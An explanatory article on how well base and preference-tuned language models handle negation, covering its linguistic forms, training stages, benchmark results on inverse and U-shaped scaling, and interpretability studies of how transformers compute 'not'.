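# How reliably preference-tuned language models handle negation and reversed meaning

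## Kinds of negation and the stages of model training

Negation is the use of a word, phrase or part of a word to reverse or deny what a statement says. Removing "not" from the warning "Do not take this medicine with alcohol", for example, turns it into an instruction to do the harmful thing. About a quarter of English sentences contain some form of negation, according to So, Lee and colleagues (2025) in *Thunder-NUBench*, a test of how well language models understand negated sentences.

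Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that learn to produce text from huge collections of text. Nearly everyone who uses one uses a preference-tuned version, which its developers have trained further on judgements of which of two responses is better. People ask these models about drugs, contracts and code, and a model that misses a "not" will often fluently answer the opposite question. This error is a meaning reversal, in which the model states or does the opposite of what the text says.

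### Forms of negation

Sentence negation denies a whole claim, as in "They have not finished the work." It switches the sentence's polarity, which is whether the sentence affirms or denies something. Negation can also apply to only part of a sentence, so "He speaks English, but not fluently" still affirms that he speaks English. Affixal negation, as in "She is unhappy," reverses a word's meaning with a prefix such as "un-", "in-" or "non-" or a suffix such as "-less".

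Antonyms, words with opposite meanings, can reverse a sentence's meaning without a negative marker, as in "The bridge is safe" and "The bridge is dangerous." Implicit negation is part of the ordinary meaning of a verb or adjective. "The pump failed to start" means that it did not start, and "the patient denies chest pain" means that the patient reports none. Implicit negation is common in medical notes. Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Language models are not naysayers*, give the example of a "normal chest x-ray scan", which implies the absence of an abnormality without using a negative word. Double negation applies one negation to another, as in "It is not true that the door is not locked."

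Opposites differ in how much they rule out. "Alive" and "dead" cover all the possibilities, so denying one amounts to asserting the other. But if Ann did not buy the car, it does not follow that she sold it. For this reason, So and colleagues distinguish negation from mere contradiction. "Born in France" and "born in Italy" cannot both be true of one person, but the second is not the negation of the first, since both are false of someone born in Peru. A model that handled "not" by substituting an incompatible word would produce sentences that look like denials but claim far too much.

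### Scope and double negation

Much of the difficulty with negation is working out its scope, the part of the sentence that it applies to. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (Truong, Cohn and colleagues, 2022) collects sentences in which the scope is narrow and the main claim is still affirmative. In "They saw not one but three dolphins", "not" applies only to "one", and they did see dolphins. In "Not for the first time, she felt utterly betrayed", she did feel betrayed. A program that negated the whole sentence whenever it found "not" would misread both.

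Word order can change what a negation applies to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) contrasts "With no job will I be happy", which means that no job would make the speaker happy, with "With no job I will be happy", which means that the speaker will be happy without a job. The two sentences differ only in the order of "will" and "I". Sometimes word order doesn't settle the meaning. "Everybody didn't leave" can mean that nobody left or that some people stayed, and a listener has to use intonation and context to tell which.

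Sentences that join two claims are also easy to negate incorrectly. Denying "He submitted the report and attended the meeting" as a whole means only that he did not do at least one of the two things. "He submitted the report and did not attend the meeting" is more specific, because it means he did the first but not the second.

In formal logic a double negation cancels out, but in ordinary English "not unattractive" is weaker than "attractive". A distinction that goes back to Aristotle, between contradictories and contraries, explains why. Two statements are contradictories if exactly one of them must be true, as with "Socrates is wise" and "Socrates isn't wise". They are contraries if they cannot both be true but can both be false. "Attractive" and "unattractive" are contraries, because plenty of people are neither. Someone who is "not unattractive" may therefore be attractive or somewhere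 in the middle, and the phrase alone doesn't indicate which.

People's judgements support this. Tessler and Franke (2020), in *Not unreasonable*, had participants read sentences such as "William is not unhappy" and place William on a slider from the most unhappy person to the most happy one. For pairs formed with "un-", such as "attractive" and "unattractive", the 114 participants in the first experiment rated the doubly negated form below the plain positive. Most ratings of the doubly negated form were slightly positive. A minority were slightly negative, which may reflect politeness, since calling someone "not dishonest" can be a tactful way of implying that they are not honest. The same participants gave "not happy" and "unhappy" about the same ratings when they saw each alone, though the two differ in strict logic. So a test that requires a model to distinguish sharply between "not happy"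 and "unhappy" applies a standard that ordinary speakers do not follow.

Counting negative words does not help either, because in some dialects the four negative words in "I ain't never done nothing to nobody" express a single denial.

### How negation reverses inference

Negation also changes what follows from a statement. "He owns a dog" entails "He owns an animal" because every dog is an animal. Negating both sentences breaks the entailment, since a man without a dog may still own a cat. The inference now runs from the general word to the specific one, so if he owns no animal, he owns no dog. Logicians call this property downward monotonicity. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) gives the example that "dance" entails "move", but "not move" entails "not dance".

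A second negation reverses the direction of entailment again, as *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* (2019) points out. "It is not true that he does not own a dog" entails "It is not true that he does not own an animal." To draw the right conclusion, a model must find each negation, work out its scope, and count how many enclose the word in question.

Prohibitions show the practical effect most clearly. "Do not give this patient antibiotics" rules out penicillin, but "Do not give this patient penicillin" does not by itself rule out other antibiotics. A model can detect the "not" in both instructions and still mishandle one by generalising in the wrong direction.

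### From base model to preference-tuned model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. "Not" is typically one token, while the "un-" of "unhappy" may or may not be a separate token. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token. It assigns a probability to every token that could follow a stretch of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. Pretraining treats "not" like any other token, so the model learns its effect only as far as doing so helps predict what people write.

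The result is a base model, which mostly just continues text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages, gives the example of a prompt that asks for the capital of France. Instead of answering, a base model might ask the same thing about Germany, as if writing a list of questions. In instruction tuning, developers still train the model to predict the next token, but on examples of instructions with good responses. The model then answers that the capital is Paris. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT recipe used on the order of 10,000 such examples, and Tülu 3, a later, fully documented recipe, used about a million.

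Preference tuning works from a different kind of information. Someone looks at two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and training pushes the model toward responses of the kind that win. There are two main routes:

- In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model on the recorded choices, so that it gives any response a single score for quality. The language model then writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring kind more likely.
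- Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. It adjusts the language model on the pairs themselves, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

In both cases the judgement covers a whole response. If two answers differ in tone, length, layout and one missing "not", the label records which answer the judge preferred but not why. A judge who overlooks the missing word in a warm, well-organised answer may therefore reward the error too. Lambert describes this stage as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, but rejects the view that post-training as a whole only changes style. Preference tuning could therefore improve a model's handling of negation if the judges notice and penalise such errors, but the procedure does not guarantee this improvement.

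Current training recipes go well beyond these steps. The "human feedback" often comes from another language model, which compares the responses in place of a person. Many developers add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward comes from a check such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Leading models now go through many rounds of training, and some developers train specialist models for separate skills and then combine what those models have learned into a single model. With so many stages, if a finished assistant handles "not" better or worse than its base model, preference tuning may or may not be the cause. Finding out requires comparing the versions saved between stages, which outsiders can do for openly documented models like Tülu 3 but seldom for commercial ones.

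### What "reliably" means in a paired test

A model handles negation reliably if it gives the right response both with and without the negation, across many subjects and wordings. Researchers usually check this with a paired test, which gives the model both versions of a prompt and compares the results. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built 648 such pairs in *How Language Models Process Negation*. In one pair, "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" should continue with "frog", and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" should continue with "dog".

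Their first measure, accuracy, is the share of prompts on which the model gives the right word a higher probability than the wrong one. They compute it separately for plain and negated prompts. Their second measure, sensitivity, is the share of prompt pairs in which adding the negation shifts the odds toward the right word, here from "frog" toward "dog", even if "frog" remains more likely.

The third measure, answer change rate, comes from *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026), which pairs questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" with negated versions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" It measures how often a model changes a correct answer when the question is negated. If a model gets 50 plain questions right and changes its answer on the negated versions of 30 of them, the rate is 60%.

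Hypothetical probabilities for the amphibian pair show how much the measures can differ. The model's "answer" here is the word it gives the highest probability.

| Model | Plain prompt | Negated prompt | Accuracy (negated) | Sensitivity | Answer change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | frog 60%, dog 1% | dog 40%, frog 5% | pass | pass | pass |
| B | frog 60%, dog 1% | frog 30%, dog 15% | fail | pass | fail |
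| C | frog 40%, dog 1% | newt 40%, frog 20%, dog 10% | fail | pass | pass |
| D | dog 20%, frog 10% | dog 20%, frog 10% | pass | fail | not counted |

Model A answers as a careful reader would. In model B, the "not" cuts the odds in favour of "frog" from 60 to 1 down to 2 to 1, a large effect but not enough to change the answer, so a user would see only the mistake. The six base models that Zhou and colleagues tested showed the same pattern as model B. Their sensitivity was above 95%, but their accuracy on negated prompts was between about 45% and 58%, where random guessing would give 50%.

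Model C changes its answer to another amphibian. This counts as a success under the answer change rate, because that measure does not depend on whether the new answer is true. The distinction hardly matters for capitals, since any city other than Madrid is a true answer to the negated question about Spain. It matters more when a question has several correct answers, and for one of their sources Yoon and colleagues kept only questions with exactly one. Model D ignores the negation but still passes on accuracy, because it favours "dog" whatever the prompt. Its failure on the plain prompt reveals this, so accuracy on negated prompts means little without the results on the matching plain prompts.

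Researchers need a model's probabilities to calculate sensitivity, but companies often don't release them. They can calculate the answer change rate from the written answers alone, so they can apply it to commercial models too.

Inserting a negation doesn't always produce a fair test pair. Yoon and colleagues generated 126,756 pairs with "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means", then removed about 17% that failed a check for grammar, clarity or scope. Most of the rejected pairs failed on scope, and 84% of those used "never", which adds a reference to time: "What is never the capital of India?" is a different question from "What is not the capital of India?" Even the questions that passed are odd, and few people would ask them. Psychologists have found that people, too, process a negation more easily when the denied claim was plausible, as in "The whale is not a fish". A low score on such pairs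 is good evidence that a model can mishandle "not", but measuring how often it does so on requests that people actually make requires tests built from those requests.

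## What pretraining, scale and instruction tuning each do to negation

Base models learn only weakly from ordinary text that "not" should change what comes next. In the amphibian test, Zhou and colleagues found that a negation nearly always moved the odds the right way, but often not far enough. They tested only base models because tuning data differ between models and would have obscured what pretraining alone produces. The weakness comes partly from what people write. For a few years, making models larger also seemed to make the problem worse.

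### Why next-token prediction teaches negation weakly

Truong and colleagues, following the computational linguist Allyson Ettinger, suggest that negated text is underrepresented in training data because people mostly write about what is the case. That can't be the whole explanation, since negation is common in English and a large model's training data contains "not" a vast number of times. Negated versions of particular facts, however, are scarce. Plenty of text implies that ibuprofen is a painkiller, but hardly anyone writes a sentence beginning "Ibuprofen isn't a type of", because there is little point unless someone has wrongly said that it is.

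The words that follow a negation also resemble the words that follow an affirmation. Almost any adjective that can come after "The film was" can come after "The film was not". Denials tend to name something a reader might have believed, so "A whale is not a" often continues with "fish", a word closely associated with whales. According to So and colleagues, "good" and "not good" also appear in similar contexts, so models that learn meaning from context tend to give them similar vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words and phrases inside a model.

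The two causes multiply. Pretraining penalises a model for its surprise at each token, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token. Take a model that predicts affirmative sentences perfectly well and ignores "not". Its extra penalty, averaged over all sentences of a given form, is

extra penalty = (share of sentences that are negated) × (average extra surprise in a negated sentence).

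If one in fifty sentences of the form "X is a Y" is negated, and ignoring the "not" adds two bits of surprise each time, the average penalty is 0.04 bits per sentence. Training still pushes the model to reduce this penalty, but only weakly compared with the push to learn facts such as that whales are mammals. So a model can become very knowledgeable while its grasp of "not" lags behind, and this lag explains much of the early evidence.

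### The larger models that did worse

The first well-known tests used BERT, a Google model from 2018 that fills in a missing word from the text on both sides of it. Ettinger (2020), in *What BERT Is Not*, and Kassner and Schütze (2020), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, gave such models factual sentences with a blank and found that negation made little difference to the words they filled in. The second paper's subtitle, "Birds can talk, but cannot fly", refers to two errors. Given "Birds cannot", a model filled in "fly". It also completed "Birds can" with "talk" if the word "talk" came just before the sentence, which showed how easily a nearby word could override facts the model had learned.

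BERT was small by later standards, and larger models were improving at almost everything else. In *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, Jang, Ye and Seo (2022) tested whether larger models were also improving at negation. The models included OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's OPT, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The study used 300 items from each of nine datasets covering common sense, sentence completion and factual questions, and posed each item with an original instruction and a reversed one. For instance, "Generate the correct answer to the following question" became "Generate the incorrect answer to the following question".

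Larger models did better on the original instructions but worse on the reversed ones, and the average of the two scores stayed near 50% at every size. A model that ignored the reversal would average 50% however well it did on the original instructions, because for each question it would pick the same option under both instructions and be right under exactly one.

Tuned models did little better. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, and T0, a model trained on many tasks phrased as prompts, both did worse on reversed instructions as their size increased. Training smaller OPT models directly on reversed instructions raised their scores on those instructions but lowered their scores on the original ones, so the average was again about 50%. These models had apparently learned to give wrong answers whatever the instruction. Three 13-year-olds who tried a sample of the questions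 beat the best method by about 31 percentage points.

Jang and colleagues conjecture that a large model ignores an unexpected negative word, much as it would a grammatical slip, because it has learned the usual patterns of text more thoroughly. They did not test this. Their test is also limited as evidence about negation, because the reversed prompts contain "incorrect", "inappropriate" or "unnatural" but never "not". Requests for a wrong answer or an unnatural ending are also unusual in training text, so a model could fail them because they are unfamiliar and still handle "The patient is not allergic to penicillin" correctly.

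### How ignoring "not" produces inverse and U-shaped scaling

Inverse scaling is a fall in performance as models get larger. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a 2022 competition to find tasks that show it. NeQA, a set of questions containing negations, was one of four tasks that did so in the first round. In *Beyond Positive Scaling*, Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) describe how they built NeQA and give the most useful account of why larger models did badly on it.

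The dataset consists of existing questions that have been negated, which swaps the right and wrong answers. For example, the original question "Pushing on a pedal is an example of" has the correct answer "force" and the incorrect answer "speed". In the negated version, "Pushing on a pedal isn't an example of", the correct answer is "speed". The dataset's 1,718 questions cover several kinds of reversal, including "not because" for "because", "unable" for "able", and an added instruction to choose the wrong answer. Every question has two options, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

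A small model that has learned nothing about pedals picks at random and is right half the time. If a larger model has learned that "force" would be correct without "isn't", but doesn't account for the negation, it picks "force" and is wrong, so its greater knowledge lowers its score.

Zhang and colleagues split the task into two parts, answering the original question and telling the negated question apart from the original, and measured each separately in OpenAI's models. Accuracy on the original questions rose roughly in a straight line with model size. The ability to tell negated questions from the originals followed an S-shaped curve, staying low in the smaller models and then climbing steeply past a size they call the transition point.

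A short formula shows how the two combine. Let *q* be the chance that a model answers the plain question correctly, and *n* the chance that it reverses its answer when the question is negated. With two options, there are two ways to get the negated question right: to know the plain answer and reverse it, or to have the plain answer wrong and fail to reverse it. If *q* and *n* are independent of each other,

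accuracy on negated questions = *qn* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *n*).

For each extra point of knowledge, this accuracy changes by 2*n* − 1 points, so learning more facts lowers the score if a model reverses its answer less than half the time and raises it if the model does so more than half the time. The figures below are hypothetical and use the same four models throughout, changing only how often each one applies the negation.

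| Model | Correct on plain questions | Negation applied 5% of the time at every size | Negation applied 5%, 10%, 75%, then 95% of the time | Negation applied 95% of the time at every size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 60% | 41% | 41% | 59% |
| Small | 70% | 32% | 34% | 68% |
| Large | 80% | 23% | 65% | 77% |
| Largest | 90% | 14% | 86% | 86% |

The third column shows inverse scaling, the fourth U-shaped scaling and the fifth ordinary positive scaling. The models' factual knowledge is the same in all three. A model family shows only the falling part of the U if its transition point lies beyond its largest model, and only the rising part if that point comes before its smallest model.

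Zhang and colleagues found all three shapes in real models when they tested four families from OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs with three kinds of prompt. When they asked the questions directly, three of the four families showed inverse scaling. When the prompt included worked examples that reasoned in steps, every family improved with size. GPT-3 went through all three shapes as the prompts became more helpful. On direct questions, performance fell with size in the original GPT-3 family, but fell and then recovered in OpenAI's further-trained "text" series. This is early evidence that tuning helps a model apply negation at a smaller size, although the two families may have differed in more than tuning.

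The direction of these results is easier to trust than the exact shapes of the scaling curves. Zhang and colleagues analysed 100 questions drawn from those on which larger models clearly did better in the original, unnegated form. That choice makes the effect easy to see, but it also guarantees that any model family that ignores negation will show inverse scaling. With 100 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so small dips between neighbouring sizes may be noise. Some of the questions are also odd. For example, "Child does not want?" has "marriage" as its correct answer and "love" as its incorrect one.

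Larger and better-tuned models soon weakened the case for a general law of inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (Wei et al., 2022) found that performance on some of the prize's tasks rose again in larger models. The inverse scaling of 2022 now looks like a stage in which models' factual knowledge had improved faster than their ability to apply a "not". It gives no reason to expect that still larger models will be worse at negation.

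### GPT-3, InstructGPT and FLAN-T5

Size and tuning may both carry a model past the transition point, but Truong and colleagues concluded in 2023 that tuning does more. Their evidence comes from two kinds of test, sentence completion and inference, which gave opposite results.

The completion test used 3,360 negated statements such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of", each with a list of wrong endings, in this case "NSAID", "painkiller", "drug" and "medicine". A model's score is the share of its most likely next words' total probability that falls on the wrong list, so lower is better. Among the openly available GPT-Neo models, the smallest, with 125 million parameters, did best. GPT-J, a related model with 6 billion parameters, scored 0.083, GPT-3 scored 0.172 and InstructGPT scored 0.195. On this measure, larger models did worse, and instruction tuning did not help.

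The measure has the same problem as NeQA, though. A tiny model that has never learned that ibuprofen is a painkiller is unlikely to produce "painkiller" in any sentence, negated or not, so it scores well only because it lacks the knowledge. A model can also avoid every word on the list by producing an irrelevant one. Truong and colleagues acknowledge this second weakness.

In a more informative variation on the test, the true statement came first, as in "An expectorant is a type of medicine. An expectorant isn't a type of", and the GPT-Neo models' error scores rose sharply. A reader would take the first sentence as a strong hint about which answer to avoid in the second, but the models tended to repeat that answer, much as BERT had repeated the word "talk". This matters in practice because prompts very often mention the thing they go on to deny.

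In the inference tests, a model reads two sentences and judges whether the second follows from the first. Three of the tests (SNLI-neg, MNLI-neg and RTE-neg) use standard datasets with "not" added to the main verb of one or both sentences. NaN-NLI, from *Not another Negation Benchmark*, tests narrow scope with sentences such as "Not all people have had the opportunities you have had." MoNLI tests the reversal of entailment with pairs such as "The man does not own a dog" and "The man does not own a mammal."

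| Test | Guessing | GPT-3 | InstructGPT | InstructGPT, told to attend to negation | FLAN-T5, told to attend to negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI-neg | 33% | 26.7% | 64.0% | 67.3% | 47.7% |
| MNLI-neg | 33% | 35.9% | 54.8% | 62.5% | 35.4% |
| RTE-neg | 50% | 52.5% | 76.7% | 80.7% | 77.0% |
| NaN-NLI | 33% | 46.9% | 64.7% | 68.2% | 37.6% |
| MoNLI | 50% | 54.0% | 47.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |

InstructGPT beat GPT-3 by 18 to 37 points on the first four tests. Adding a sentence stating that the question required reasoning about negation raised InstructGPT's scores slightly further, though it had not helped the untuned models. Enlarging the GPT-Neo models had almost no effect on their scores on these tests.

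Truong and colleagues used FLAN-T5, an openly available Google model tuned on many tasks written as instructions, to compare the effects of instruction tuning and scale. At 11 billion parameters, it is about a sixteenth of GPT-3's size, yet they describe it as better than GPT-3 on most of the inference tests. They infer that instruction tuning has a much greater impact than scale. Their accuracies support this less strongly than they suggest, since FLAN-T5 is clearly ahead on only two of the five tests, SNLI-neg and RTE-neg. It is behind by half a point on MNLI-neg, 4 points on MoNLI and 9 points on NaN-NLI. FLAN-T5's prompt also included the extra sentence about negation, while GPT-3 had the ordinary prompt. The gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT is much stronger evidence that some form of tuning helps.

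It is harder to say what InstructGPT learned from its tuning. OpenAI had not disclosed the data, and Truong and colleagues warn that it might have contained tasks very similar to the tests. A model that has practised judging pairs of sentences as true, false or neither will do better on a test in that format, whether or not it has learned anything about "not". InstructGPT was also trained with reinforcement learning, not just on example responses, so its improvement cannot be credited to instruction tuning in the narrow sense. Truong and colleagues used two versions from OpenAI's commercial service, text-davinci-001 for GPT-3 and text-davinci-003 for InstructGPT, and the comparison does not establish that both started from the same pretraining.

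The result on MoNLI suggests that at least part of the improvement was shallow. InstructGPT did worse than chance, and fell to 40% when told to attend to negation. Truong and colleagues suspect that it had learned the usual inference from "dog" to "animal" and applied it to negated sentences, where the inference runs the other way. ChatGPT, its successor, made the same mistake in an explanation it wrote for a similar item. But ChatGPT did well enough on a few other difficult items that Truong and colleagues caution that their findings might not apply to newer models.

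### Base and tuned versions of newer models

A cleaner comparison is between a base model and the finished version that the same developer made from it. So and colleagues compared 13 such pairs from the open-weight families Gemma 2 (Google), Qwen3 (Alibaba), Llama 3 (Meta) and Mistral. Their test, Thunder-NUBench, has 1,261 questions, each with a sentence and four options. The correct option negates the whole sentence. The other three are a sentence that negates only part of the original, one that is incompatible with it but isn't its negation, and a paraphrase.

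They scored each model in two ways. In completion scoring, they appended each candidate sentence to the prompt and took the one the model rated most probable. In option scoring, the prompt listed the four candidates, labelled A to D, and the model chose a letter. Random guessing would score 25%. The results below cover nine of the 13 pairs, using the shorter of two sets of instructions and no examples in the prompt.

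| Model | Completion, base | Completion, tuned | Option, base | Option, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 43.6% | 51.6% | 23.6% | 50.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.0% | 50.8% | 46.8% | 55.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 43.5% | 45.2% | 36.2% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.4% | 46.4% | 47.4% | 53.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.7% | 61.1% | 48.5% | 65.7% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 47.4% | 52.6% | 56.8% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 45.3% | 41.6% | 34.9% | 43.8% |
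| Qwen3 8B | 47.4% | 44.2% | 69.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | 48.9% | 44.0% | 70.8% | 66.1% |

Tuning usually helped, as So and colleagues conclude, but how much it helped depends heavily on the scoring method. Across all 13 pairs, the tuned version gained an average of 7.7 points when choosing a letter but only 1.0 point in completion scoring. The base version of the smallest Gemma model, for example, did no better than guessing when choosing a letter, yet it ranked the correct sentence first 43.6% of the time in completion scoring. It could evidently distinguish the sentences to some extent but not express this by choosing a letter, so much of its 27-point gain from tuning must come from learning to answer multiple-choice questions.

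Putting examples in the prompt provides a second check, because they can show a base model the format without changing the model. With ten examples, the tuned models' average lead in option scoring shrank from 7.7 points to 2.6, and Mistral Small's 12-point lead disappeared. Training directly on negated sentences also left base and tuned models nearly equal. After So and colleagues trained both versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 3,772 sentences paired with their correct negations, the base version reached 77.4% in completion scoring and the tuned version 77.1%, so general-purpose tuning had given that model no lasting advantage on this skill.

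In the Qwen3 family, by contrast, all five tuned models scored 3 to 8 points below their base versions in completion scoring, and the three largest also fell in option scoring. With longer, step-by-step instructions, the losses were mostly smaller, and the 8B model gained slightly in completion scoring. So and colleagues don't identify a cause. Post-training may have shifted these models towards a conversational style in which a bare sentence or letter is a less natural reply, and the scores may reflect this shift more than any loss of understanding. Because the comparison covers all of post-training, it can't tie the Qwen3 losses or the Mistral gains to a single stage.

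The base models also show the effect of size alone. From the smallest Qwen3 base model to one with more than twenty times as many parameters, accuracy rose from 34.9% to 70.8% in option scoring but only from 45.3% to 48.9% in completion scoring. Scale greatly improved the models' ability to compare four sentences side by side, but did very little to make the correct negation the most probable continuation. Truong and colleagues ranked tuning well ahead of scale, but that ranking does not hold generally here. Size made the larger difference in option scoring, while in completion scoring the tuned Mistral 7B beat every base model, including one more than three times as large.

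The kinds of error have changed since BERT. With the same short instructions and completion scoring, the tuned Llama 3.1 8B got 54% of the questions wrong, and in about three-quarters of those errors it chose the sentence that negated only part of the original. It almost never chose the paraphrase, which a model that ignored negation might choose. Most of its errors were therefore denials with the wrong scope, and they were most common in sentences that join two claims. People find such distinctions hard too. Eleven adults fluent in English averaged 78% on a sample of 50 questions, with individual scores from 58% to 96%. Given the same detailed instructions as those adults, the commercial models GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, scored 93.6% and 91.5% on the full set. Their developers have not released base versions, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that performance came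 from tuning.

Accuracy alone can't show whether post-training changes how a model processes a negation or only how it presents its answer, so Westhelle and Moreira (2026) examined the models' internals in *NegNLI-BR*. Their benchmark of inference questions in Brazilian Portuguese separates "important" negations, which change whether the second sentence follows from the first, from "unimportant" ones, which do not. For example, if the question is whether a man bought a dog, "The man did not buy a dog" contains an important negation and "The man, who was not tall, bought a dog" contains an unimportant one.

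One study inserted negations into sentences and measured their average effect on the models' internal representations, using neutral filler words as a control. Important negations had a stable effect that differed from those of unimportant negations and filler. Post-training generally made the representations more sensitive to negation, which suggests that it does more than teach a model the format of a test. Many of the recent models, including small ones, also did well on the inference questions.

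Greater internal sensitivity to negation is an improvement, but it does not guarantee a correct answer, as the base models in the amphibian test showed. Finished models also fall short. Yoon and colleagues reported in October 2026 that recent open and commercial models gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37% to 71% of cases.

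## How a transformer computes "not" and where it fails

A model may give the same answer to a question and its negation because the "not" had no effect on the model's internal computation, or because something later in the computation outweighed that effect. Both cases produce the same written answers, so researchers have measured and altered the internal computations of openly available models to tell the two cases apart.

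These models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each token has its own vector, and every layer adds to it in two steps. First, attention heads copy information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the vector of the current one, with weights that set how much comes from each. Then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately. The model predicts the next word from the vector of the last token in the prompt, so "not" can change the answer only if attention heads carry its effect to that token, either directly or through other tokens.

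For many factual prompts, the model can get the answer by adding up separate clues. In "The Colosseum is in the country of", the word "Colosseum" favours Italian things and "country" favours names of countries, and together they give "Italy". Zhou and colleagues point out that negation doesn't work this way, because "not" can apply to any concept and favours no answer of its own. The model has to combine "not" with the words it negates.

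They considered two ways a model could compute "not" in the prompt "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". In suppression, the model makes animals in general more probable and then makes amphibians less probable. In construction, it forms a representation of "not an amphibian" that makes words such as "dog" more probable. Earlier work on language models had found attention heads that lower the probability of the words they attend to, which suggested that models use suppression.

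### From "not" to "dog"

Zhou and colleagues traced the computation in the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which have 32 layers each. They found both mechanisms, but construction contributed more.

In the early layers, attention heads move information about "not" to the position of "amphibian". The researchers recorded the vectors at that position for plain and negated prompts and fitted a simple classifier to tell them apart. By layer 4, it was almost perfect on prompts left out of the fitting. This shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found a compatible order, in which early layers mainly encode whether a sentence is affirmative or negated, and a signal for whether it is true, regardless of polarity, becomes dominant in the middle layers.

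Next, attention in the middle layers carries the combined meaning to the final prompt position. Here the evidence is causal, and it comes from two kinds of intervention:

- In path patching, the researchers ran the model on the plain prompt and saved what attention in a few neighbouring layers added at the final position. They then ran the negated prompt with those saved outputs in place of its own. If the model's preference flipped from "dog" to "frog", those layers mattered to the negation.
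- In ablation, they disabled the attention in those layers and put nothing in its place. The final token could attend only to itself and to a marker at the start of the text. Those two tokens already receive 64% to 80% of its attention on average, so the restriction is less likely to disrupt everything else the model does.

Each method covers a weakness of the other. Patching removes the effect of "not" but also inserts evidence for "frog", so either change could cause a flip. Ablation only removes information, so a flip must come from the removal. In Llama, both methods identified the layers around 14.

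To find out what these layers contribute, Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens, which treats an intermediate vector as the model's final output and uses it to score words. The highest-scoring words included "solid" for "not a gas" and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". A separate language model checked the ten highest-scoring words at each of layers 10 to 18 and found at least one that fitted the negated phrase for more than 80% of prompts. Among the lowest-scoring words, it found some related to the original concept, such as "Europeans" for "not in Europe", for just over 30% of prompts. Both counts peaked at layer 14.

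The 80% figure is lenient, because a single fitting word among ninety is enough. It shows that construction is common, but not that the constructed meaning is accurate. "Solid" is not the negation of "gas", because liquids aren't gases either, and "America", which the model favoured for "not in Asia", leaves out Africa and Europe.

In the last step, MLPs in roughly layers 17 to 25 turn the constructed meaning into a specific answer. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break each MLP output vector into a sum of a few learned components. After a prompt about operating systems that are not open source, one component promoted "Windows" and ".exe". This step is the least certain, because they found such readable components for only 8 of the about 20 prompts they inspected by hand.

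Results of this kind can also depend on the test sentences. Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, found negation-sensitive heads in layers 4 to 6 of GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019. On their own template sentences, disabling these heads weakened the model's response to negation by their measure, but on an outside set of 360 sentence pairs, doing so slightly strengthened the response. Zhou and colleagues used only four templates, so their account could also be specific to its prompts.

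### Late attention that favours "frog"

These steps explain why the base models are highly sensitive to negation, but not why their accuracy on negated prompts is low. The last column of the table suggests a cause.

| Base model | Accuracy, plain prompts | Accuracy, negated prompts | Sensitivity | Accuracy, negated prompts, late attention disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
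| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

For the last column, Zhou and colleagues disabled all attention at the final position from a chosen layer to the end of the model. Accuracy on negated prompts rose by 8 to 21 percentage points without any new training, so some of the late attention must have been lowering accuracy. The researchers attribute this to shortcut heads, which promote "frog" because of its association with "amphibian", whether or not the prompt contains "not".

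The best layer to start from ranged from about halfway through the model in Llama to about four-fifths of the way through in Qwen2.5. By that point, accuracy on plain prompts had nearly reached its normal level, so attention in later layers did little to improve it. In Llama, helpful and harmful attention lie close together. Disabling a narrow band of layers around layer 14 sharply lowered accuracy on negated prompts, while disabling one around layer 17 raised it.

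These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the best starting layer using the same prompts they used to measure the improvement. Even with late attention disabled, the models got about a third of the negated prompts wrong. Shortcut heads therefore explain some of the errors, but this experiment doesn't show that they explain most of them.

Zhou and colleagues looked for the origin of the bias by testing versions of the open model OLMo 2 saved during pretraining. Accuracy on negated prompts fell steeply early in pretraining, then recovered and levelled off. A model that guessed would have stayed near 50%, so the fall means that the early model systematically chose the answer to the plain prompt. The researchers suggest that shortcut heads had formed by then, but they measured only the model's accuracy at these stages, not the behaviour of its heads. The same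 dip would appear if the model learned facts before it learned to apply "not", which is how Zhang and colleagues explained U-shaped scaling.

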